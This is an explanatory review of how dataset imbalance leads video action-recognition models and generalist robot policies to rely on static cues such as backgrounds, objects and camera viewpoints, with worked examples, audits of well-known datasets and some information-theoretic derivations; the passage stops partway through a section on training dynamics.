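# Static shortcuts in video and temporal models: how dataset imbalance creates them and why they cause errors on other classes

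## Static cues, motion and the meaning of an unseen class

Action recognition is the task of naming what someone does in a video, usually by choosing one label from a fixed list. Models learn it from clips that people have labelled or captioned. A model can often pick the right label from the background or an object in the clip, without following the action. It then makes errors when the same background or object appears in a clip of a different action.

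*TROVE* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model VideoCLIP-XL tends to misclassify clips of "swinging on something" when trees are in view. Varma and colleagues found this pattern with an automated search through the model's errors. They attribute it to the model's reliance on trees when it assigns another label, "climbing tree", which covers clips of people going up or down trees. This reliance doesn't hurt accuracy on "climbing tree", because nearly all of those clips contain a tree. The errors fall mostly on swinging clips with trees, so checking only the accuracy on "climbing tree" would not reveal them.

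### Static cues, motion evidence and shortcuts

A static cue is anything visible in a single frame, such as a background, an object or a colour. Motion evidence is information available only from the differences between frames or from their order. A photograph of a half-open drawer shows the drawer but not whether someone is opening or closing it. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* that one frame is often enough to label the object, while labelling the verb typically takes several.

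Static cues can appear in the foreground as well as the background. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes background cues, such as the golf course behind a golfer, from foreground cues, such as a swimmer's swimsuit or a cyclist's helmet. Foreground cues are harder to remove because they are attached to the person whose movement defines the action, so cutting away the background leaves them in place.

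A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data by using a cue that does not define the class, so it fails when the cue appears without the class or the class without the cue. An example is labeling a video "climbing tree" because it shows trees. This definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

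Static bias is a model's reliance on static cues where the task calls for motion evidence. Terms vary somewhat between papers. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) uses "background bias" when the background drives the prediction and "single frame bias" when one frame is enough for the model to predict the action. *REPAIR* (2019) applies "static bias" to datasets and uses "static bias dependency" for models. Data and model need separate terms because a dataset can contain a cue that a particular model never uses. The simplest choice is to use "imbalance" for the data and "static bias" for the model.

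Only some classes call for motion evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues built one subset of classes that people find hard to recognise without several frames, and another that people recognise easily even when the frames are shuffled. Relying on a static cue is a much more serious problem in the first subset.

### Two kinds of imbalance

Class imbalance is common and means that some classes have more training examples than others. For example, the training set of Kinetics-400, a large collection of YouTube clips, has between 250 and 1,000 clips per class. Co-occurrence imbalance occurs when a cue appears much more often with one class than with others. The invented counts below show that either imbalance can occur without the other.

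| Training set | Class | Clips on a golf course | Clips elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance only | Golf swing | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Class imbalance only | Walking | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Co-occurrence imbalance only | Golf swing | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Co-occurrence imbalance only | Walking | 25 | 475 | 500 |

With class imbalance only, nine clips in ten are golf swings whether or not there is a golf course in view. A model may come to favour the larger class, but the grass does not help it predict the class. With co-occurrence imbalance only, the grass is very informative, because 95% of the clips on a course are golf swings. The classes are already the same size, so equalising the number of clips per class, a standard remedy for class imbalance, would change nothing. Real datasets contain many cues and many classes, and audits condense such counts into measures of association.

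The rule "golf course means golf swing, anything else means walking" ignores motion entirely and labels 950 of the 1,000 clips correctly. It also scores about 95% on test clips drawn from the same source in the same proportions. Per-class scores do not reveal the problem, because the rule gets 95% on both golf swings and walking. All its errors are on cue-conflicting clips, in which the cue appears with another class or the class appears without its usual cue. The rule gets every one of these wrong, but they make up only one test clip in twenty. On a test set with equal numbers of clips in all four cells, it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

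Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons, which are smaller, at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore separate the two by shape, position or the number of white pixels. A test set drawn at random from the same pictures (an i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed, test set) cannot show which of these rules the network has learned. More test clips of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not identify the rule. Only data that differs systematically from the training set can do that, such as pictures with the positions scrambled.

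### Three senses of "unseen"

Papers on this problem often promise better performance on "unseen" material, and they do not all mean the same thing.

In the mildest case, the class is known, but the training data rarely or never shows it with the cue now in view, or rarely shows it without its usual cue. *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition* (2021) gives the example of surfing, which a model would fail to recognise indoors if it had tied the action to a background of water and sky. The class may have hundreds of training clips, but none in that setting.

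An unseen combination is a pairing, such as a verb with an object, that is absent from training although both parts were present. Suppose the training clips show people opening bottles and closing drawers, but never opening a drawer. A model that has learned to predict "closing" whenever it sees a drawer will give the wrong verb for the new pair. Ahn and colleagues define the possible labels as all pairs formed from a set of verbs and a set of objects, and the unseen combinations as the pairs missing from the training set. Every verb and object still appears in training. To succeed, a model must recognize the same verb across different objects, which is difficult. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, observe that opening a door, a zipper and a mouth look drastically different, though in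 each case parts move aside to reveal what lies behind.

The class itself can also be absent from training, which happens in two different tasks. In zero-shot recognition, the model has to name a class for which it had no labelled examples, usually through its text description. If "swinging on something" is such a class and "climbing tree" is not, trees in the clip can lead the model to answer "climbing tree". In open-set recognition, the model has to classify the known classes and flag inputs that belong to none of them, but it does not have to name the new class. *SOAR* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model can mistake an unknown action for a known one because the scene is familiar. For example, it might classify a picnic on a golf course as a golf swing.

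Zhai and colleagues also describe the reverse failure, in which a model rejects a known action as unknown because the scene is unfamiliar. This is the same kind of error as in the indoor surfer example, although it shows up in an open-set test.

A static cue can mislead a model in every one of these cases for much the same reason. The model has linked the cue to a training class, and the link persists when the cue appears with something else. The cases still need separate tests, because recognizing surfing indoors doesn't show whether a model can flag an action that was absent from its training data.

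The term "unseen class" often needs qualifying. In the "zero-shot compositional action recognition" task that Ahn and colleagues study, only the pair of verb and object is unseen, not the verb or the object itself. The distinction between seen and unseen classes is also less clear for models trained on captions, because captions come without a class list. VideoCLIP-XL may have been trained on no clips labeled "swinging on something" but on many captions about swings.

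### Models

Research on static bias covers four main families of model. An ordinary image network slides small filters over the height and width of a picture. A 3D convolutional network also extends each filter through time. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter, for example, covers a small patch across three successive frames and can respond to change within it. Video transformers, such as the TimeSformer base model in Kobayashi and colleagues' work, cut the frames into patches and compute how much weight each patch should give to others in the same frame and in other frames. Both 3D convolutional networks and video transformers usually output a score for each class on a fixed list.

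A temporal vision-language model compares an image sequence with text in a shared representation. One encoder turns the sequence into a vector, another does the same for each candidate label, and the model picks the label whose vector is closest to that of the sequence. The list of labels can therefore change without retraining, which makes zero-shot recognition possible. VideoCLIP-XL is one such model. Varma and colleagues also study models that use medical images taken at different times, instead of video frames, to assess the progress of a disease.

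Ahn and colleagues exclude video language models, which take in video frames and produce text answers, from their study because these models often provide no standard, reproducible scores over a fixed set of labels. Without such scores, it is harder to tell how close a wrong answer came to being chosen.

All four can take in several frames, but none has to use what changes between frames. For example, a 3D filter with the same weights in each of its three time slices adds three frames together, so its output is the same whatever order they come in.

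### Datasets

Four datasets recur throughout this work. The oldest is HMDB51, which Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues (2011) assembled from films and web video. Their paper, *HMDB*, reports 6,766 clips in 51 classes, with at least 101 clips in each. The official download page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, now lists 6,849. Kuehne and colleagues already recognised the problem of static shortcuts, writing that in an ideal unbiased dataset, a low-level feature such as colour should not predict the action.

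A year later, Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) collected 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 classes for *UCF101*. The clips of each class fall into 25 groups, and those in one group share features such as a background or an actor. A split that ignored these groups would put the same room in both the training and the test set, so Soomro and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups. This stops a model from succeeding by recognising a particular swimming pool, but the model can still use pools in general as a cue for breaststroke.

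*The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes Kinetics-400, which has 400 classes and 306,245 clips of about ten seconds. Each clip comes from a different video to avoid repeated sources. To find the right moment in a long video, Kay and colleagues ran image classifiers, such as one for "climbing tree", over single frames and cut the clip around the strongest responses. Human workers then confirmed that the action took place, but the method probably still favours moments that are recognisable from a still picture.

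Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, designed Something-Something so that the object alone should not reveal the class. They gave crowd workers templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", each of which is a class, and asked them to film the action with objects of their own choosing. They also grouped similar actions, including pretended ones, and encouraged workers to perform several with the same object, because they expected networks to infer the class from objects visible in individual frames. *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (Mahdisoltani et al., 2018) describes the second version, which has 220,847 videos in the same 174 classes. Letting workers choose the objects still allows some co-occurrence imbalance, because some pairings, such as dropping paper, are much more likely than others, such as drinking from a plastic bag.

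### When context is fair evidence

Not every use of a static cue is a fault. Kuehne and colleagues note that most sports are tied to a location, and give the examples that swimming is always in water and most skiing is on snow. Some Kinetics classes, such as those for different wind instruments, differ mainly in the object. Geirhos and colleagues note that many shortcut opportunities come from natural relationships; for example, grazing cows usually stand on grass.

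Sometimes a static cue is part of the class's definition. Playing the violin requires a violin, so detecting one is part of recognizing the action. It isn't enough, because people also appear on video holding instruments they aren't playing. Similarly, "climbing tree" requires a tree, but many clips with trees don't belong to the class.

When a static cue merely accompanies a class, a model should weigh it against the motion, as the golf example shows. In the set with co-occurrence imbalance, a golf course is 19 times as likely in a golf-swing clip as in a walking clip (95% against 5%). If the two classes are equally common, a model that uses only the scene should assign a clip on a golf course a 95% probability of showing a golf swing. Suppose the movement in that clip is 100 times as likely in a walking clip as in a golf-swing clip. If scene and movement are independent within each class,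 the combined odds of a golf swing are 19 to 100, or a probability of about 16%, so the model should favor walking even though the scene still raises the probability of a golf swing.

Relying on context is an error when the static cue overrides available motion evidence, or when the model applies the training ratio where it no longer holds. For example, every clip from a camera fixed above a golf course shows the course, so the scene favours neither label and the factor of 19 should shrink to 1. But if the movement is hidden and the setting resembles the training data, guessing from the scene is about the best a model can do. Citing earlier work, *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning* (2023) similarly reports that static bias may help when every test class is known, but can leave a model vulnerable when unknown classes appear.

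Incomplete labels can also make correct predictions look like errors. Kay and colleagues point out that a Kinetics clip of someone texting while driving a car will probably have only one of those two labels, though both are classes in the dataset. A model that predicts "driving a car" from a steering wheel may therefore be marked wrong even though the person is driving. This is one reason they prefer to check whether the correct label is among a model's top five predictions.

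## Audits of datasets: how a cue comes to predict one class

A dataset audit measures how well a static cue predicts the class. Some audits only count how often the cue appears in each class, while others train a simple classifier on the cue alone.

### A red background and four directions

Suppose a training set has 1,000 clips in each of four classes: an object moving north, south, east or west. A red background appears in 90% of the "south" clips and 3% of the clips in each other class.

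| Background | North | South | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 900 | 30 | 30 | 990 |
| Other | 970 | 100 | 970 | 970 | 3,010 |

Of the 990 clips with a red background, 900 show southward motion, so the probability of "south" given red is 900/990, or about 0.91. If the background is unknown, the probability of "south" is 0.25, because the four classes are the same size.

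Cramér's V summarizes the table in one number. It is 0 if background and class are unrelated and, in a table with two rows, 1 if every class either always or never has a red background. The calculation compares the actual counts with those expected if background and class were unrelated. Since 990 of the 4,000 clips are red, each class would then have 247.5 red clips and 752.5 others. Each of the eight cells contributes the squared difference between its actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count. The cell for red "south" clips contributes 652.5²/247.5, or about 1,720, and all eight add up to about 3,048, which is the chi-squared statistic. With two rows, V is the square root of this statistic divided by the number of clips, which is √(3,048/4,000), or about 0.87.

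The best rule based only on redness answers "south" for red clips and another direction for the rest. It labels 1,870 of the 4,000 clips correctly, or 47%, so the background alone doesn't identify the class even though V is 0.87. The cue has more influence when a model combines it with uncertain motion evidence.

Red is 30 times as likely in a "south" clip as in a "north" clip (90% against 3%). Suppose the object in a red clip is small and blurred, and its apparent movement is 10 times as likely in a "north" clip as in a "south" clip. Combining these ratios as in the golf example gives odds of 30 to 10, or 3 to 1, for south. The scene outweighs the movement here, the reverse of the golf example.

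Predicting "south" is the best choice when clips come in the same proportions as the training set. Among red clips with this ambiguous movement, three show southward motion for every one that shows northward motion, so a model that followed the movement would be wrong three times in four. Now suppose the proportions change so that red backgrounds are equally common in all four classes, while the individual clips look the same as before. Red is no longer evidence for either direction, and the movement alone gives odds of 10 to 1 for north. A model that still applies the factor of 30 keeps predicting "south" and is wrong on 10 of every 11 such clips.

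### Where the imbalance comes from

Part of the imbalance exists in the world itself, because many actions usually happen in one kind of place. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018) point out in *RESOUND* that a classifier could separate "basketball dunk" from "soccer juggling" by the court or field in the background, although the two movements have little in common. How people appear on screen can also be a cue. Videos of military marching usually show groups in uniform from a distance, while videos of hair brushing are mostly close-ups of faces.

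The choice of classes can also make a cue predict one class. Li and colleagues note that "playing piano" is the only class with pianos in both UCF101 and ActivityNet, another collection of web videos, so a piano detector is enough to pick out the class. If the list also included "moving a piano" and "tuning a piano", the piano would be a much weaker cue, even though the clips of people playing would be the same.

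The way people collect clips matters too, and *REPAIR* uses coloured digits to show why collecting more in the same way does not help. Each digit in MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits, was given a colour drawn from a distribution specific to its class. For example, most 3s might be one shade and most 7s another. A small network trained on the coloured digits scored very well on coloured test digits. On the original greyscale digits, its accuracy fell as the link between colour and digit became stronger, and with the strongest link it was close to the 10% expected from guessing. More digits coloured by the same procedure would only have given the network more evidence that colour predicts the class. Li and colleagues make the same point with a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. More tosses of that coin give a more precise estimate of 0.3 but no information about ordinary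 coins.

Shortcuts also arise when a dataset covers few combinations of verbs and objects. In the earlier example, every training clip with a drawer showed someone closing it, so the drawer predicted the verb perfectly. Something-Something has milder cases. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Tearing [something] into two pieces". Few things are easy to tear, and paper rarely appears in other classes, so a sheet of paper is enough to suggest the label.

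Finally, researchers can create an imbalance by pooling datasets that have none. For example, one laboratory might film people pushing cups in a white kitchen, and another might film people pulling drawers in a wooden workshop. Within each laboratory's dataset, the background never varies, so it cannot predict the action. In the pooled data, a model can tell from the background which laboratory made a clip, and therefore which action it shows.

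### Scoring a dataset by what single frames reveal

Counting works for a known cue such as redness, but a video contains too many possible cues to count them all. Li and colleagues instead measured how well a classifier can do when it receives only one kind of information. Their bias score is log(M/M₀), where M is the accuracy of the best classifier restricted to that information and M₀ is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means the information doesn't help tell the classes apart.

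To estimate the score, they used three image networks designed by other researchers. One had been trained to recognise objects, one scenes and one the attributes of people. They left these networks unchanged, trained only a linear classifier on their outputs for single frames, and averaged its predictions over 25 frames of each test clip, ignoring the order of the frames.

UCF101 scored 4.09 for scenes, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 60% from scene features alone, since the logarithm is natural and guessing gives about 1%. Objects gave higher scores than scenes in all eight datasets. The table below converts five of the object scores into accuracies and lists each dataset's maximum possible score, which is the logarithm of its number of classes.

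| Dataset | Classes | Object score | Highest possible score | Accuracy from object features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.79 | about 72% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 3.93 | about 46% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.62 | about 75% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 5.99 | about 23% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 3.87 | about 9% |

The accuracies cast some doubt on Li and colleagues' conclusion that Kinetics, the largest dataset, is also the most biased, and that size therefore does not prevent bias. Kinetics has the highest bias score partly because it has so many classes, and object features classify far less of it correctly than of UCF101. KTH, a small early dataset with six classes, has almost the same score as Diving48, yet object features correctly classify about 72% of KTH and 9% of Diving48. The coloured digits and the coin are better reasons to doubt that size helps.

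Li and colleagues built the Diving48 dataset to keep static cues weak. It has 18,404 clips of competitive dives in 48 classes, which differ in take-off, number of somersaults and twists, and body position in flight. Every clip shows a diver, a board and a pool, so their presence doesn't help identify the class. Models were more accurate with more frames. The accuracy of C3D, a 3D convolutional network, rose from 11.5% with 8 frames to 27.6% with 64.

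A year later, *REPAIR*, by two of the same researchers, replaced the earlier score with one that lies between 0 and 1 for any number of classes. It defines bias as the ratio I(Z;Y)/H(Y). The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class label Y, measured here in bits. It is 2 bits for four equally common classes, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. The mutual information I(Z;Y) is the average amount by which knowing the static features Z reduces this uncertainty.

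For the red-background dataset, the mutual information is about 0.54 bits and the bias is about 0.27, far below the Cramér's V of 0.87. V is high because the clips in each class either nearly always have a red background or nearly always lack one. The bias is low because most clips are not red, and a background that isn't red still leaves three likely directions. An audit that calls an association "strong" or "weak" without naming its measure is therefore hard to interpret.

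*REPAIR* also describes a way to reduce the bias by selecting among existing clips. The procedure gives every clip a weight, then alternates between training a classifier on static features alone and lowering the weights of the clips that this classifier classifies easily. Billiards clips with a visible pool table and harp clips with their parallel strings ended up with low weights, while clips of people pushing each other often kept high ones. Keeping only the highest-weighted clips made the datasets less biased, whereas discarding the same number at random changed the bias very little.

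Reducing the static bias of the training set improved the model modestly. The researchers trained I3D, a 3D convolutional network, on 12 Kinetics classes that also exist in HMDB51, then tested it on HMDB51. Its mean average precision, a score that rewards ranking the right clips first, rose from 61.5% with all the training clips to between 63.1% and 63.5% with the selected 75%, 50% or 25%. Seven of the 12 classes improved as the bias fell. The classes that had transferred worst, such as hugging and somersaults, tended to gain the most, probably because their static cues differed most between the two datasets.

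### Describing the frames in words

The three scores of *RESOUND* are hard to separate because an image network that has learned to recognise objects also responds to backgrounds. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) separates the cues by turning them into text. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described eight evenly spaced frames from each clip. A language model then reduced each description to a list of objects, a list of activities, or verbs with no objects. An object list such as "person, stage, wall, curtain" contains no information about movement except what the objects imply.

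Shvetsova and colleagues then tried to predict the class from these lists in two ways. The first compares the list with the class names using a text model that has never seen the dataset's training labels. This model can link a piano to "playing piano" through general knowledge, so they call the result common sense bias. The second trains a linear classifier on the dataset's own training clips. This classifier can also learn accidental links, for example between mirrors or flowers and "apply makeup", and they call its result dataset bias.

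| Dataset | Objects, without training | Objects, with training | Verbs, with training | Test clips solvable from objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3% | 80.3% | 73.5% | 73% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% | 42.2% | 55% |
| Moments in Time | 21.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 24% |
| Something-Something, version 2 | 5.3% | 13.6% | 12.2% | 7% |

The last column is stricter than the others because it counts only the clips that all nine variants of the classifier labelled correctly. By this standard, a list of objects is enough to classify more than half of the test clips in Kinetics-400. The share is much lower for Something-Something, as its designers intended, but at 13.6% it is still more than 20 times the accuracy of random guessing among 174 classes.

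Shvetsova and colleagues interpret the gain from training as evidence of links specific to each dataset. But some of the gain probably comes from the classifier learning how a dataset uses its labels and which words LLaVA tends to choose for certain scenes. The object lists may also contain information about the action, not just static cues, because a vision-language model that recognises a golf swing from the player's pose could mention a club that is barely visible. To check the descriptions, seven people looked at 100 frames from UCF101 and confirmed 87.6% of the 761 listed objects. The researchers reviewed the rest and classified 45 objects, or 6% of all those listed, as invented.

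They also found that, with full descriptions and no training, the best single frame of each Kinetics-400 clip gave 48.0% accuracy, the same as the sequence of all eight frames. But they chose that frame by how well it led to the correct label, which a real classifier could not do, so the tie is not strong evidence that order is irrelevant. The middle frame, a fairer choice, gave 39.7%. The sequence may therefore help mainly because it is more likely to include an informative frame.

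*Only Time Can Tell* (2021) uses human annotators instead of a model. They watched clips with the frames in shuffled order, and the classes they could no longer recognise became the "temporal classes". The paper's stated reason for this choice is that any computational method would bias the selection. This concern applies to the other audits, because a clip that one static classifier fails to solve may still be easy for a better one.

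### Clips with the person removed

The audits described so far train a separate classifier on the static cues. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (2022), instead tested 74 publicly released action recognition models on clips with the people removed. They used one network to find the pixels that belong to a person in each Kinetics-400 validation clip, and another to paint over them with plausible background.

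The best version of each model scored 47.6% to 59.0% on the clips without people, compared with 69.9% to 82.4% on the original clips. The models therefore kept about 70% of their accuracy without seeing the person who performs the action. Guessing among 400 classes would give 0.25%. Models that received fewer frames kept slightly more of their accuracy. The TSN model kept 67.9% with 8 frames and 69.4% with 3, though this difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

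Later papers sometimes misreport this test. Fukuzawa and colleagues give the accuracy as about 50%, which is roughly right, but they say the models were trained on clips without people. Chung and colleagues did not retrain any models. All 74 had been trained on ordinary clips with people in them, and had still learned enough about the surroundings to name the action from those alone. Training on clips without people would instead test how much a model could learn from the surroundings when it had nothing else to learn from. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) ran that kind of experiment on Kinetics by masking all the humans and retraining a model. They found that context was clearly sufficient for some classes, such as parasailing and driving a tractor. They also give an example of the resulting errors, in which 3D convolutional networks label a video on a soccer field as "shooting goal (soccer)"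 whatever the person is doing there.

Chung and colleagues removed only the person from their test clips, so the "background" still includes objects such as a coffee mug or a violin, and a violin is fair evidence for "playing violin". Handled objects can also keep moving, so the clips may still contain some motion evidence. On the other hand, the painted-over clips look unlike anything in the training data, which probably lowers the models' accuracy somewhat. The 70% is therefore a rough measure of how much the models can infer without seeing the person, and it overstates how much they depend on scenery in the ordinary sense.

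The results for Kinetics-400 also show how much an audit depends on its tools. Object features gave about 23% in 2018, while lists of objects gave about 61% in 2025. The dataset's clips hardly change, apart from videos that disappear from YouTube, but image and language models have improved a great deal. Each such audit therefore gives a lower limit on what static cues can reveal, and a low score, such as that of Diving48, could rise with a better classifier.

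### Pooled datasets: the case of robot demonstrations

The most complete study of pooling datasets comes from robotics. A generalist robot policy is a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Researchers train such policies to imitate recorded demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this pooling creates shortcuts. Their task differs from action recognition, but the cue they study, camera viewpoint, is visible in a single frame, and their derivation applies to any pooled dataset.

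Let u be the factors that should determine a robot's behaviour, such as the instruction and the target's position, and let v be an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint. The pool combines two datasets of equal size. Within each dataset, u and v are independent, and the two datasets share no values of either variable. The question is how much information v gives about u in the pool.

The first step is to find the entropy of u. To specify its value, one can first say which dataset it comes from, which takes 1 bit because both are equally likely, and then say which value it is within that dataset. The second part takes H(u₁) bits in one dataset and H(u₂) in the other, so on average

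H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2.

The same reasoning gives H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂))/2.

The second step is to calculate the mutual information between the viewpoint and u. No viewpoint occurs in both datasets, so knowing the viewpoint identifies the dataset, which gives 1 bit of information about u. Within a dataset, the viewpoint and u are independent, so the viewpoint adds nothing more. The mutual information is therefore exactly 1 bit.

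Xing and colleagues normalise it by dividing twice the mutual information by H(u) + H(v). If C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and

normalised mutual information = 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4).

If each dataset has only one target and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, because the viewpoint determines the target. If each dataset has four equally common targets and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the result is 1/3.

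Xing and colleagues conclude that more diversity within the datasets weakens the shortcut, which is true in a limited sense. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however large C becomes, and the viewpoint still identifies the dataset without error. But as C grows, the viewpoint leaves more about the target undetermined. With C at 8, it narrows the eight possible targets to four, so a policy that used only the viewpoint would choose the right target one time in four instead of every time. Using the instruction would therefore improve its accuracy much more.

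They also derive an upper bound for datasets that share some values, 1 − C/(C + 4 − S), where S is the probability of the shared values summed over both factors and both datasets. S runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap, where the bound falls to 0 and the shortcut should vanish. However, the proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both datasets, a condition that the stated result omits. Datasets that share every viewpoint and target can still create a shortcut if they contain them in very different proportions. For example, two datasets could contain the same two targets and the same two viewpoints, with target A and viewpoint X each appearing in 90% of the demonstrations in the first dataset and 10% in the second. The overlap is complete, so the bound is 0, but the normalised mutual information of the pool is about 0.32. The red background is a similar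 case, since it occurs in all four classes and still predicts one of them.

#### The audit of Open X-Embodiment

Open X-Embodiment pools robot datasets with more than a million recorded demonstrations. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its datasets, a selection used to train several policies. They used two pretrained image networks to convert the first image of each demonstration into a vector, and calculated how similar the vectors were within each dataset and between datasets. They did the same for the instructions with a text encoder.

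The images within each robot dataset were much more alike than those in image datasets such as ImageNet. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than these. Most of the robot datasets contained fewer than ten different tasks, and the datasets formed separate clusters with little visual overlap. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset. The robot datasets are therefore close to the case in the derivation, where each dataset has low diversity and shares little with the others.

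Some datasets were also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, people in the background moved and the tasks changed over the course of the recording, so background became linked to task. In CMU Stretch, each scene had its own tasks. In Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the tasks, which created clusters but no shortcut.

Policies trained on this pool made the kind of error that the audit suggests. Xing and colleagues tested three of them in a simulator that imitates scenes from two of the datasets, Bridge and RT-1. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, all three policies consistently carried out "pick up the coke", a task found only in RT-1.

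#### Experiments in simulation and on a real robot

Xing and colleagues then created the imbalance deliberately in LIBERO, a simulator with a robot arm. They used ten tasks in which the arm must put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl starts in a different position in each task, and the instruction mentions this position. They built pairs of datasets in which one range of camera angles always came with one set of positions, and another range with another set. They then tested policies trained on these datasets on the opposite pairings. They measured the success rate and also had people watch every trial and score it as 1 if the robot clearly followed the viewpoint, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear. The average score is the degree of shortcut learning.

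The experiments tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives only images, and MiniVLA and π₀, which also receive instructions. Diffusion Policy and MiniVLA were trained from scratch, while π₀ had already trained on large robot datasets. All three failed completely on the opposite pairings when the two datasets covered narrow ranges of viewpoints that were far apart. Success rates rose above zero when each dataset covered a wider range or when the two ranges were closer together. The scores improved before the success rates did, so the policies first stopped going to the wrong place and only later learned to complete the task. Varying the bowl's position more also helped the two policies with instructions. It did not help Diffusion Policy, probably because, without an instruction, that policy had less information about which part of the image was important.

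The researchers chose camera angles around the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the experiments show the direction of the effect but not how much variety a typical dataset needs.

Xing and colleagues made a dataset more varied by increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, but they gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint alone identified the task. MiniVLA's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

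The real-robot test used an arm, two cameras and only 20 demonstrations per dataset. In the first dataset, filmed by the left camera, the robot put a tissue bag on a plate. In the second, filmed by the right camera, it put a snack bag there. Both bags were always on the table, so either the instruction or the viewpoint was enough to tell which one to take. After training on both datasets, π₀ was tested on each instruction with the other camera's view. It often took the bag that the robot had moved in that camera's demonstrations. Its average shortcut score was 0.6, and it succeeded in 20% of the trials.

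When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, the shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%. When they instead generated an artificial view from the other camera for every image, the score fell to 0.15 and the success rate rose to 55%. In another experiment, a banana and a watermelon each had their own camera and background, and pasting the fruits into each other's scenes lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.25.

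The effects are large, but each condition had only ten trials, with one robot and one policy. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, and no comparison condition added demonstrations without linking the two cameras, so the extra demonstrations could explain part of the improvement. The result with artificial views partly addresses this concern, because the success rate more than doubled without new demonstrations.

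### When a model ignores the cue

A model need not use every cue an audit finds. Suppose a model for the four directions receives only optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. A plain red background that stays still does not show up in this input, so the model cannot use it. Cramér's V would still be 0.87, because it depends only on the counts.

Ordinary models also differ in how much they use the same cues, and the size of the difference depends on the dataset. *REPAIR* compared three models' accuracy on randomly reduced versions of each dataset with their accuracy on versions reduced to weaken static cues. On UCF101, a network that processes each frame separately was 21 percentage points less accurate on the versions with weaker cues, TSN (which received differences between frames) was 12 points less accurate, and I3D was 6.5 points less accurate.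 On Kinetics, all three models lost 13 to 15 points.

Shvetsova and colleagues found similar variation when they removed the test clips that were solvable from objects alone. On Kinetics-400, one model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 71.9%, and a weaker model's fell from 61.4% to 36.9%. Larger models and those with more training data generally lost less accuracy. These losses don't directly measure reliance on objects, because clips that show the right object clearly may also show the action clearly, and removing such clips makes the test harder for any model.

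Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their robot study also did not identify which of the many correlations in Open X-Embodiment the policies trained on it use.

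## Theory and inserted cues: why training adopts the shortcut

Audits do not explain why a model would use a static cue even when the motion is visible and identifies the class on its own. Much of the explanation lies in how training changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For one clip, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 0.01 if p is 0.99. At each step, gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The gradient of a clip's loss with respect to the score of its correct class has size 1 − p, so a clip that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence has almost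 no further influence on the weights, whether that confidence comes from the movement or from a static cue such as grass.

### The easier feature lowers the loss first

In the golf dataset with co-occurrence imbalance, 950 of the 1,000 clips are cue-aligned. Suppose a very small model receives two numbers for each clip. The scene number is +1 on a golf course and −1 elsewhere, and the movement number is +0.1 for a golf swing and −0.1 for walking. The movement number always matches the label, but it is a tenth the size of the scene number, to represent the greater difficulty of extracting motion from frames. The model multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results to get the log odds of a golf swing. Both weights start at 0.

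At first, p is 0.5 for every clip. The average pull on the scene weight is 0.45, because 950 clips pull it one way and 50 pull it the other. The average pull on the movement weight is only 0.05, even though all 1,000 clips pull it the same way, because the movement input is so small. After one step, the model follows the scene and labels 95% of the clips correctly.

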